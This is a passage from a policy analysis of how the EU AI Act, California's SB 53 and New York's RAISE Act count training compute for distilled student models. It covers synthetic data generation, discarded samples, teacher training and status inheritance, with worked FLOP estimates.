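| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | 1.8 × 10^24 | Not specified |
| Export rule of 2025 | Not enforced | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25, or 1.8 × 10^23 if the teacher is open |

### How industry and researchers count

For measuring training compute, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body for safety, recommends treating a system as one model only if its parts were trained together end to end, at least partly. If a developer joins several separately trained models and trains the combination further, the compute from all of them counts. A chat model and a safety filter that only work side by side are two models, and their compute is counted separately.

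Under this test, a teacher and its student are separate because training on the student's errors updates only the student's parameters. The student's count is therefore 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the Forum mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data.

The brief's reasons for its other exclusions are harder to reconcile with leaving the teacher out. The Forum would not count discarded versions of a model, because their information does not explicitly enter the final one. It also would not count forward passes repeated to save memory, because they do not make the model more capable. But a teacher does make the student more capable, and its information reaches the student, though only through its outputs. The hardest case is a teacher that a company trains only to distil it and never releases. It resembles a discarded version, but much of the student's ability comes from it.

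The Forum's exclusion of discarded versions can also greatly reduce the count by itself. If the developer in the example trained three versions of the student and kept the best, it would have used 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the count would still be 1.8 × 10^24. The state laws probably give the same count, since they refer to the original training run in the singular. The Forum also proposes that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

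Epoch AI uses much the same convention in its estimates. It adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting, and leaves out ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data. Its figure for a distilled model therefore covers only the student's own training run, and EU law may require a different figure.

### The case for the rule

The developer knows the compute figure before training starts, because it depends only on the student's size and the amount of training data. It stays the same if the teacher is later used to train more students, is moved to a separate company, or is used to screen the student's data for dangerous material.

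California's legislature asked for much the same qualities. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The own-run rule does very well on the first two criteria.

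Student training compute is harder to verify if the developer generates text and trains on the same chips. In the example, the hardware logs show a total of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and an auditor needs the student's parameter and token counts to work out that 1.8 × 10^24 of it went to training the student. Still, the developer holds all of those records, whereas checking a teacher's training may mean asking a competitor.

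Leaving students out arguably does little harm. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute. If so, a threshold on each model's own run will cover the strongest teachers, and regulators will learn what such models can do before weaker copies spread. SB 53's findings include the aim of following the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but also an acknowledgment that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

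This argument depends on the teacher being covered, and a foreign or secret teacher may not be. Even when the teacher is covered, the student can be easier to misuse than the teacher, for instance because its developer publishes the parameters or trains it without the teacher's safeguards.

### The case against it

Epoch AI made the fullest case against this way of counting in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Some of their evidence concerns compute that the own-run rule does include. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Their best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They think using the same amount of compute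 for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

They found a similar jump in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. These cases count against any rule that only adds operations together. Including the teacher's operations would not fix this, because one FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model as much as many FLOP of pre-training.

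Counting only the student's own run would also leave out the work in two other examples. Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Moonshot AI used models to build whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. There is no agreed way to count the work of building these environments, and even a rule covering "synthetic data" might not cover it.

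Counting only the student's own training run also leaves out the compute used to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong reward model and a "universal verifier". Under SB 53, scoring the student's answers could well count as computing for reinforcement learning, but training the reward model beforehand looks like training another model.

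Counting only the student's own training run is a sound way to measure the compute used in that run, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI and their co-authors suggest research into better measures, more testing of models, and rules aimed at applications or whole organisations, though they do not conclude that regulators should stop using compute.

The American laws already take account of a company's size, but only if it has a model above 10^26 operations, and most of the duties then apply to that model. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also consider how much a company spent on developing AI over three years, including what it paid to train a teacher and generate data. Suppose a large company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils the example student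 from it. In California the company must publish a safety report for the teacher but not for the student. If the student causes a serious incident, the law encourages but does not require the company to report it.

A lower threshold would cover such student models without counting the teacher's compute. California's Department of Technology can recommend this change. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review the threshold every two years, considering advances in algorithmic efficiency, but would only allow the department to raise it.

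## Counting the generation of training data

The European Union applies a version of the generation rule at its 10^25 FLOP threshold. The rule adds the compute used to generate the student's data to the student's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Under this rule, the example student's total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including 1.6 × 10^24 for generating data.

The teacher also processes its prompts, which takes the same two operations per active parameter for each token. Short questions add little compute. But some developers have a teacher rewrite web pages as clean explanatory prose. If each page is as long as its rewritten version, processing the pages takes another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

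### Discarded outputs

So far the student has trained on everything the teacher wrote. If the developer instead keeps only a share k of the text, and the discarded answers are about as long as the others, then

generation compute ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens kept ÷ k

In every row below, the student in the example trains on 2 trillion tokens generated by the teacher, and its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

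| Share kept | Tokens the teacher writes | Generation (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| One in two | 4 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| One in five | 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| One in ten | 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.78 × 10^25 |
| One in a hundred | 200 trillion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.62 × 10^26 |

The student's counted compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the developer keeps less than about 19.5% of the generated text. If the developer keeps only a tenth, generating all the text, including what is discarded, takes almost nine times as much compute as training the student.

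Whether discarded text should count depends on how much it helped the student. If the teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, the developer needs about ten attempts to get one correct solution, so the nine failures are part of the compute that solution required. If the developer is only choosing the best-written answer, each extra attempt soon adds little. If a grader's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so ten times the compute raises the best score by only one standard deviation. Counting discarded text therefore tends to overstate what heavy filtering adds to the student's abilities.

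### Recital 111 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Under recital 111, that amount includes computation used to make the model more capable, such as by generating synthetic data. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. Here it explains a phrase in the article, so a provider would struggle to argue that generating data never counts. The recital leaves open whether to count the computation used to generate discarded or bought text, or to train the teacher.

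The European Commission answered some of these questions in the annex to its July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Two ways of counting

Paragraph 118 of the Commission's guidelines defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose (the 10^23 test), a provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether the model carries systemic risk (the 10^25 test), the provider counts the cumulative amount described in recital 111.

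The narrower count keeps many small models below the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a little under that threshold. If generation also counted toward it, the model would cross it once the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the running example had generated about 31 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text the smaller model trained on. A small developer can also work out the narrower figure from its own records, and the Commission wanted a test that many such developers could easily apply.

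The two counts can put a model above the systemic-risk threshold but below the general-purpose one. Suppose the teacher writes 12.5 trillion tokens and the same small model trains on the best tenth. Its cumulative count is just above 10^25, while its narrower count is still below 10^23. The systemic-risk category is only for general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to find that this one is general-purpose. It could do so, because 10^23 is only indicative and a model below it can qualify if it is competent at a wide enough range of tasks.

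#### What goes into the cumulative count

As a general rule, the Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Paragraph 120 applies this to synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The provider must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for discarded samples. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

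Paragraph 121 adds the earlier training of any parameters that the new model reuses. Paragraph 122 then lists compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in data generation;
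- training parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt text the developer collected from the web without knowing who or what wrote it, but the exemption also covers datasets labeled with the model that generated them, for which the reason is weak. If the teacher's 2 trillion tokens are public, the example student's total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, however much text the teacher's developer discarded.

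The exclusion for failed experiments fits poorly with the rule on discarded samples. A developer that generates a dataset, finds that it does not help and deletes it can exclude the compute, but a developer that keeps a tenth of the dataset must count all of it. The rules are harder to apply to a dataset of problems that the teacher only sometimes solves. Suppose the developer keeps one token in seven, and 30% of all the generated text was for problems that the teacher never solved. Counting everything gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while leaving out the unsolved problems gives 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The wording of paragraph 120 covers all discarded data, but the reason for the rule does not apply to the attempts at unsolved problems, because no answer that the developer kept depended on them.

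The Commission exempts only the training of reward models, and the annex does not mention using them to select training data. The general rule seems to cover this use, because choosing better training text makes the student more capable. Suppose the developer keeps one answer in five, which puts the student at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and chooses the answers with a reward model that has 70 billion active parameters. The reward model uses 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to process all 10 trillion tokens, and counting this brings the total to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP.

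By the same reasoning, a provider can probably leave out the compute used to screen data for dangerous material, because this screening contributes nothing to the model's capabilities. The Commission does not list it as exempt, however. In the example, the student's total would then exclude the 8 × 10^24 FLOP that the teacher would use for screening. The argument fails if the same pass over the data also removes badly written pages, since that can improve the model's capabilities.

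#### The 30% margin

The Commission's 30% margin relies on the provider's best judgement, but the provider must document its assumptions and how uncertain they are. A provider that honestly reports just under 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used nearly 1.3 × 10^25. The same margin could put the student, at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well above 10^25.

A provider can also make much larger errors if it estimates generation compute from its hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieve. Chips generating text often have low utilisation because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Suppose the teacher's chips achieved 10% while generating the 2 trillion tokens. A provider that assumed the 50% typical of a training run would report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for generation,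 when the true figure is 1.6 × 10^24.

Counting from the number of parameters and tokens avoids this error, and is usually easy for generation if the developer ran the teacher itself. The provider must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so running the teacher at lower precision saves time and money but does not lower the count.

### The April draft and the July text

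In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published a draft for consultation. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* included in the cumulative compute count activities that were part of training or "directly feeding into" it, such as synthetic data generation. It excluded research, small test runs and other work before the main pre-training run, as well as methods that improve a model only while it is in use.

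The draft did not distinguish between public and private synthetic data. It recognised that a provider might have used another company's model or bought a finished dataset, and might not know how many outputs the supplier had rejected. The provider could then make a reasonable estimate and document its method. The AI Office evidently already meant to include discarded samples, since the rejection rate would not matter if only the outputs that were kept counted.

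| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Exempt |
| Discarded samples | Implied, through the rejection rate | Count expressly |
| Data from another company | Reasonable estimate allowed | No specific provision |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not addressed | Exempt |
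| Training reward models | Not addressed | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Simplifications that change the result by under 5% presumed valid | Within 30% overall |

The final version is more favorable to providers on most of these points. The exemption for public data lowers the example student's count the most, from 3.4 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the text is public. The exemption for parent models may only make explicit what the AI Office already intended, since people don't ordinarily describe training a teacher as generating synthetic data.

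Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, predicts further changes as the technology develops, but there is little sign of any so far. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the firm describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text and the first date is exactly a year late.

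The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects how providers count compute. A technical standard is also unlikely to settle the matter soon. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Industry's objection

Industry asked the Commission not to count any compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, gives two reasons. It argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset. It also argues that developers cannot technically isolate the compute behind the portions they do use.

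The annex contains no direct reply to this objection. The closest is paragraph 120, where the Commission kept generation in the count and expressly added discarded samples. If the whole batch counts, nobody has to work out how much compute produced the samples that were kept. The exemption for failed experiments also answers part of the objection, since a developer need not count the compute used to generate a dataset it abandoned.

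The claim that isolating the compute is infeasible seems too strong for a developer that runs its own teacher. If the developer knows how many tokens the teacher wrote for each dataset, it can estimate the compute by multiplying that number by twice the teacher's active parameter count. The industry paper also defends compute as a metric partly because providers must track it anyway to calculate energy consumption. The claim is more convincing for old datasets, mixtures of several models' text and anything from outside the company. Erben and colleagues, who had no product to protect, also gave missing records as a reason to leave out generated text.

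The objection about unused data exposes a gap in the annex, which does not discuss data saved for later models. Suppose the teacher writes 6 trillion tokens, and the developer picks 2 trillion at random for this student and stores the rest for later models. Counting all 6 trillion instead of only the 2 trillion used would raise the student's total from 3.4 × 10^24 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure seems right. The Commission's reason for including discarded samples does not apply here, because the developer neither rejected the other 4 trillion tokens nor needed them to obtain the 2 trillion.

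### Why the teacher's running counts but its training does not

The Commission does not explain why it exempts the teacher's training. One good reason is that the developer ran the teacher to make this student's data, whereas the teacher's training has usually served other purposes as well. The test in recital 111 is whether an activity was meant to improve the model in question. The exemption also prevents the same training run from being counted again in every student's total. In the running example, the teacher is far above 10^25 FLOP, so its developer already has to assess its risks if it is sold in the EU.

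Paragraph 122 of the guidelines exempts a teacher's training even when a company trains the teacher only to distil it and never sells it. The reasoning is weaker in this case, because all of the training was meant to improve the students, which is what recital 111 describes, and in most cases nobody has to assess the teacher. The guidelines cannot override the Act, so the Court of Justice could disagree with them, but a provider that followed them would have a strong defence.

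The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This wording seems meant for models that learn from their own outputs, so that the provider does not count the same training twice, once as the model's own and once as its parent's. It is very unlikely to mean that the provider may leave out the model's own training.

Technology's Legal Edge interpreted the guidelines differently, as adding the original model's compute to the total for a distilled or quantized variant. This interpretation fits paragraph 121 for quantization, which stores the same parameters with less precision. However, it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 122 when a student starts from random parameters and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

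Generation compute is also a weak sign of capability because it depends on the teacher's size and hardly at all on its quality. Suppose another teacher has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 80 trillion tokens. Its training took the same 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the example teacher's, and its text might be nearly as good, but each token takes a quarter of the compute to generate. If the developer keeps a tenth of the text, a student of the smaller teacher has a total of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.78 × 10^25 for a student of the larger one. Only the larger teacher's student is over the threshold, although the two students might perform about equally well.

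The generation rule also applies only one step back, to the compute used to generate the student's own training data. If an older model wrote much of the teacher's training data, that compute counts toward the teacher's total but not the student's. But if one model drafts a text and another rewrites it for the student, both models' forward passes count toward the student's total, because both helped generate its data.

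### When the teacher supplies only logits

The annex does not mention a teacher that reads existing text and supplies only its logits. For the example student, distilled on all 10 trillion tokens, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP if that teacher's compute counts and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if it does not.

On the better reading of the guidelines, the teacher's forward passes count even when the teacher only scores text written by people. A provider could argue that paragraph 120 covers only synthetic data, and that scoring such text creates none. But the general rule in paragraph 119 is wider, and the Commission adds that compute directly contributing to parameter updates should always count. In distillation, the student's updates are calculated from a loss that includes the teacher's probabilities. The Commission also exempts only the parent's training, and could easily have exempted running the parent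 too. The guidelines and the Joint Research Centre framework agree on logits but not on generated text.

If the teacher's forward passes contribute directly to parameter updates, they also belong in the narrower count for the 10^23 test. Suppose the Commission's example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, were trained on the logits of an 8-billion-parameter teacher over the same 3.3 trillion tokens. The teacher's passes would add 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP and bring the total to 1.28 × 10^23, so the model would count as general-purpose. If the teacher had generated the training text instead, its compute would probably not have counted in this test.

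It is also unclear whether published logits are exempt. They could count as "synthetic data which is publicly accessible", but the Commission's reason for the exemption does not apply to them, because nobody could mistake a file of probabilities for ordinary web text.

### Text from another company

Paragraph 120 applies to any model trained on private synthetic data, whoever generated the data. The student's provider therefore has to estimate the compute used to generate the data even if it bought the data from another company. A developer can't avoid this requirement by moving its teacher model into a separate company, unless that company publishes the data.

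How well the buyer can estimate the figure depends on what it bought. A company that sends prompts to another company's model and filters the answers itself knows how many tokens it received and how many it discarded, but often not the model's number of active parameters. A company that buys a finished dataset may not know the rejection rate either. If the seller's model has between 100 and 800 billion active parameters, and the seller kept between a twentieth and half of its output, then generating the 2 trillion tokens took between 8 × 10^23 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an eightyfold range.

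No calculation from that information will be accurate to within 30%. The AI Office's draft addressed this by explicitly allowing reasonable estimates. The final annex requires only the provider's best judgement. This probably leads to the same result, but a buyer with poor information cannot know how far the Commission will accept its guess.

The price can sometimes narrow the range. At Heim and Koessler's figure of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a seller charging $3 million could use about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP before losing money. The student's total would then be at most about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. This limit holds only if the seller has one customer for the dataset, since a seller with ten could spend ten times as much.

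The simplest solution would be for the seller to state how much compute it used, but the annex does not require this. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on their models. But according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, under the third draft of the EU's code of practice, these providers would have disclosed training compute only to the authorities. A seller may well treat its rejection rate as a trade secret too.

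It is also unclear whether a dataset that anyone can buy is "publicly accessible". The reason for the exemption suggests that it is not, because a buyer knows what it bought and from whom. If a company trains a student on its own chatbot's past conversations, the compute used to generate the answers arguably falls outside recital 111, because the teacher wrote them for customers and not to improve the student. However, the general rule in paragraph 119 does not depend on intention, and would include compute that contributed to the student's capabilities.

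Regulators would find most of these estimates hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including about compute. Claims about the compute used to generate training data would be among the harder ones to verify, because a teacher model that is also a commercial product may generate the data on the same chips that serve its customers.

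## Regulating a student because of its parent

Under status inheritance, a student model is regulated if its parent is, however little compute its own training took. The parent is either the teacher the student learned from or the model whose parameters it started with. A regulator only needs to know whether the parent is regulated, so it doesn't have to estimate how much compute went into the student's data.

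At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, status inheritance and full inheritance give the same result for the example student, because the teacher alone exceeds the threshold. The rules can give different results when no single parent exceeds it. Suppose a student learns from two teachers that each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Full inheritance puts the student above 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, over the American threshold of 10^26. Under status inheritance the student stays unregulated, since neither teacher is over the threshold. A student can be regulated under status inheritance but not under full inheritance only if a regulator covers the teacher for some reason other than its compute.

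### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

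The legislature added that floor to the clause three days before the vote, according to the dates in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. In the New York State Senate's original bill, the $5 million was part of the definition of a large developer, the kind of company with most of the duties under the bill. A large developer must have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The Senate's first amended version kept this arrangement.

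| Version | Which distilled models it covered | What "compute cost" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 27 March 2025 | All those distilled from a frontier model | Cost of training the model |
| First amended version, 3 June 2025 | All those distilled from a frontier model | Cost of training the model |
| Second amended version, 9 June 2025 (passed 12 June) | Only those costing over $5 million | Cost of the final training run |
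| Replacement, signed 27 March 2026 | No separate clause | Not used |

Under the earlier versions, but not the final one, a large developer that spent $500 distilling a small model from its frontier model would have needed a written safety protocol before releasing the small model.

#### Which students it would have caught

At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million pays for about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A student with 30 billion active parameters would reach that cost by training on about 40 trillion tokens, four times as many as the example student. At the same price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a teacher would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet the $100 million test. The act used cloud prices at the start of training, so if prices halved, the compute needed to reach either dollar amount would double.

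The example teacher was trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model. If it had trained on 60 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, its training would have taken 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP and cost just over $100 million, enough to qualify. But the example student's own training costs about $1.3 million, so the clause would still not have covered the student.

Distillation from logits could change that result. If the teacher scores all 10 trillion tokens while the student trains, its forward passes arguably belong to the final training run, which then costs about $6.9 million. If the developer computes and stores the logits beforehand, the final run costs $1.3 million again. The clause might therefore cover the student in only one of these cases, even though the student would be the same in both.

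The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers training on the larger model's logits and on text it generates. The definition sets no minimum share of teacher data, so a student that takes a fifth of its training text from the teacher would seem to qualify. A student trained by reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades its answers probably would not, because researchers usually distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

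The definition also excludes a student as large as its teacher, but it does not specify how to measure size. A mixture-of-experts student with 30 billion active parameters and 500 billion in total would be smaller than a 400-billion-parameter teacher if only active parameters count, but larger if all parameters count.

New York's rule depended on cost and capability as well as on parentage. The requirement of similar capabilities answers an obvious objection to status inheritance, that it would regulate weak students of strong teachers. But someone has to test both models and decide how similar they must be. If the teacher scores 90% on a test and the student 80%, the act gives no way to tell whether their capabilities are similar.

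The clause also went back only one generation, because it applied only to a model distilled from one that was itself over the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds. If a developer distilled a frontier teacher into an intermediate model below those thresholds, and then distilled that model into a final student, the clause would not cover the final student.

The clause would have had little effect on small companies. The version that passed gave duties only to large developers, and a company that distilled a single model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have had to make 17 such models to spend more than $100 million. Universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered expensive students made by companies that had already trained frontier models. Those companies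 would have had to publish a safety protocol for each such student, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

#### How the clause disappeared

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, agreed to replace much of it. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) (S. 8828) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that defines a frontier model only by the number of computing operations.

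The distillation clause was therefore probably dropped because of the wider deal, not because of an argument about distillation. California's law had no such clause to copy.

The repeal also removed a requirement that addressed the same problem in a different way. The 2025 act required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how it would test whether its model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer of a teacher model would therefore have had to consider some of the model's possible students before releasing it. The new article's list of what a developer's safety framework must cover has no equivalent requirement.

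### When a student is the same model as its teacher

In the EU, a student can inherit its teacher's status by counting as the same model. Paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines lists distillation, quantisation and merging parameters as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore takes a broad view of a model, whose lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf.

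A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. If a distilled student is part of its teacher's lifecycle, the teacher's provider already has these duties for the student, whatever the student's own compute.

The example student probably begins a lifecycle of its own. The Commission's paragraph refers to later development "of the model", and training a separate student does not change the teacher. A footnote also describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The student fits that description well because it starts from random parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. One could still argue that every student a provider distils from its own teacher is covered, since the Commission names distillation explicitly and the student could not exist in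 its present form without the teacher's pre-training run.

Paragraph 122 supports this. It exempts the training of parent models used in distillation, which would do little for a provider's own students if each were the same model as its parent. The most sensible reading is that distillation continues a model's lifecycle when it changes an existing model, but not when it is part of a new foundational run. For instance, a provider that trained several specialised versions of a model and distilled their skills back into one would be further developing the same model.

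The footnote gives no number for "large". If a developer trains a small student from random parameters on 200 billion tokens of its teacher's text, it is hard to say whether this is a new foundational run or a late step in the teacher's development.

#### Inherited parameters

Paragraph 121 covers models that reuse parameters, either by merging models or by starting from an existing one. The provider adds the compute that trained those parameters to the new model's total. The new model does not inherit a parent's status directly, though the result is often the same.

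The pruned student introduced earlier keeps 30 billion (7.5%) of the teacher's 400 billion active parameters and retrains on 1 trillion tokens, but its count includes all 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the teacher's training. Retraining adds 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and, if the teacher supplies logits, its forward passes add 8 × 10^23, for a total of about 4.9 × 10^25. A student of the same size that starts from random parameters and learns from the teacher's private text has a count of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The pruned student's count is about 14 times as high, and only it exceeds the threshold, even if the two perform equally well.

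A good reason to treat them differently is that the pruned student's parameters come directly from the teacher's training run. The provider can see this without a theory of how much the student learned from the teacher. But the paragraph sets no minimum for how much of the student must come from the teacher. Read literally, it would also attribute the teacher's entire compute to a student that copied one layer from the teacher and started all its other layers from random values.

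#### When another company makes the student

Paragraph 23 does not apply when an unrelated company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is then presumed to be one too under paragraph 70. This is the plainest form of status inheritance, because the presumption does not require adding up any compute.

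This rule will rarely apply. A third of the example teacher's compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that pruned the teacher to 30 billion parameters would become a provider only after retraining it on about 89 trillion tokens. If the company does not know the teacher's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, and the company would become a provider after about 18.5 trillion tokens.

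Training a student from random parameters on another company's text is not a modification at all, because the teacher's parameters do not change. The company is simply the provider of a new model. The guidelines thus seem to give these results for the example teacher's students:

| Student | Who makes it | Same model as the teacher? | Does its maker have systemic-risk duties for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
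| Pruned, 1 trillion tokens | Teacher's provider | Yes | Yes |
| Pruned, 1 trillion tokens | Another company | A modified version | No, the change is too small |
| Random start, private text | Teacher's provider | Probably not | Probably not, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Random start, private text | Another company | No | No, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Commission can still designate any of these students as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

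The one-third limit assumes that a modification's compute is a good guide to how much it changes the model. The law firm DLA Piper doubts this in Technology's Legal Edge. It has seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. It therefore thinks a modification could count as significant well below the limit. The guidelines allow this, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

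### Does a distilled model carry its original's compute?

DLA Piper also take a much broader view of distillation. In their reading, if a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the compute counted for its distilled and quantised versions must include the original model's compute, so a smaller version remains a general-purpose model if the larger one was.

This is right for a quantised or pruned model, but it conflicts with paragraph 122 for a student that starts from random parameters. The conflict is even stronger at 10^23 FLOP, the threshold DLA Piper are discussing, because only compute that directly contributes to updating the student's parameters counts towards it. The teacher's training updated only the teacher's own parameters.

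Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, some of them generated by the example teacher. Its own training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. In DLA Piper's reading, its total is more than 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's capabilities could still make it a general-purpose model, but its teacher's compute would not.

DLA Piper may have had paragraph 23 in mind, since that paragraph mentions distillation and quantisation together. If so, they are partly right about the outcome, because a version that the provider distils while developing a model has the same status as that model. But it has that status because it is the same model, not because the original's operations belong in a separate count for the student.

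### Relying on the parent's safety assessment

A parent's status can also reduce a provider's work. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies sign voluntarily, sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter treats fine-tuned versions, and versions with different tools or safeguards, as versions of one model. The provider has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and any that many people use, even if they are small. But it need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

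The code also has a category of "similarly safe or safer models", which providers compare with a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as a reference if it has gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the provider has reported on it to the AI Office. A provider need not publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe or safer model. It can also skip the usual independent evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

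The comparison seems to depend on what the models do, not on how the provider made them. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it involves comparable performance on benchmarks. Whether one model was derived from the other may have mattered more in earlier drafts of the code. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published templates for companies' safety frameworks. Its template for the third draft, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, has a section called "Safely derived models". In its template for the final code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the corresponding section is called "Similarly safe or safer models".

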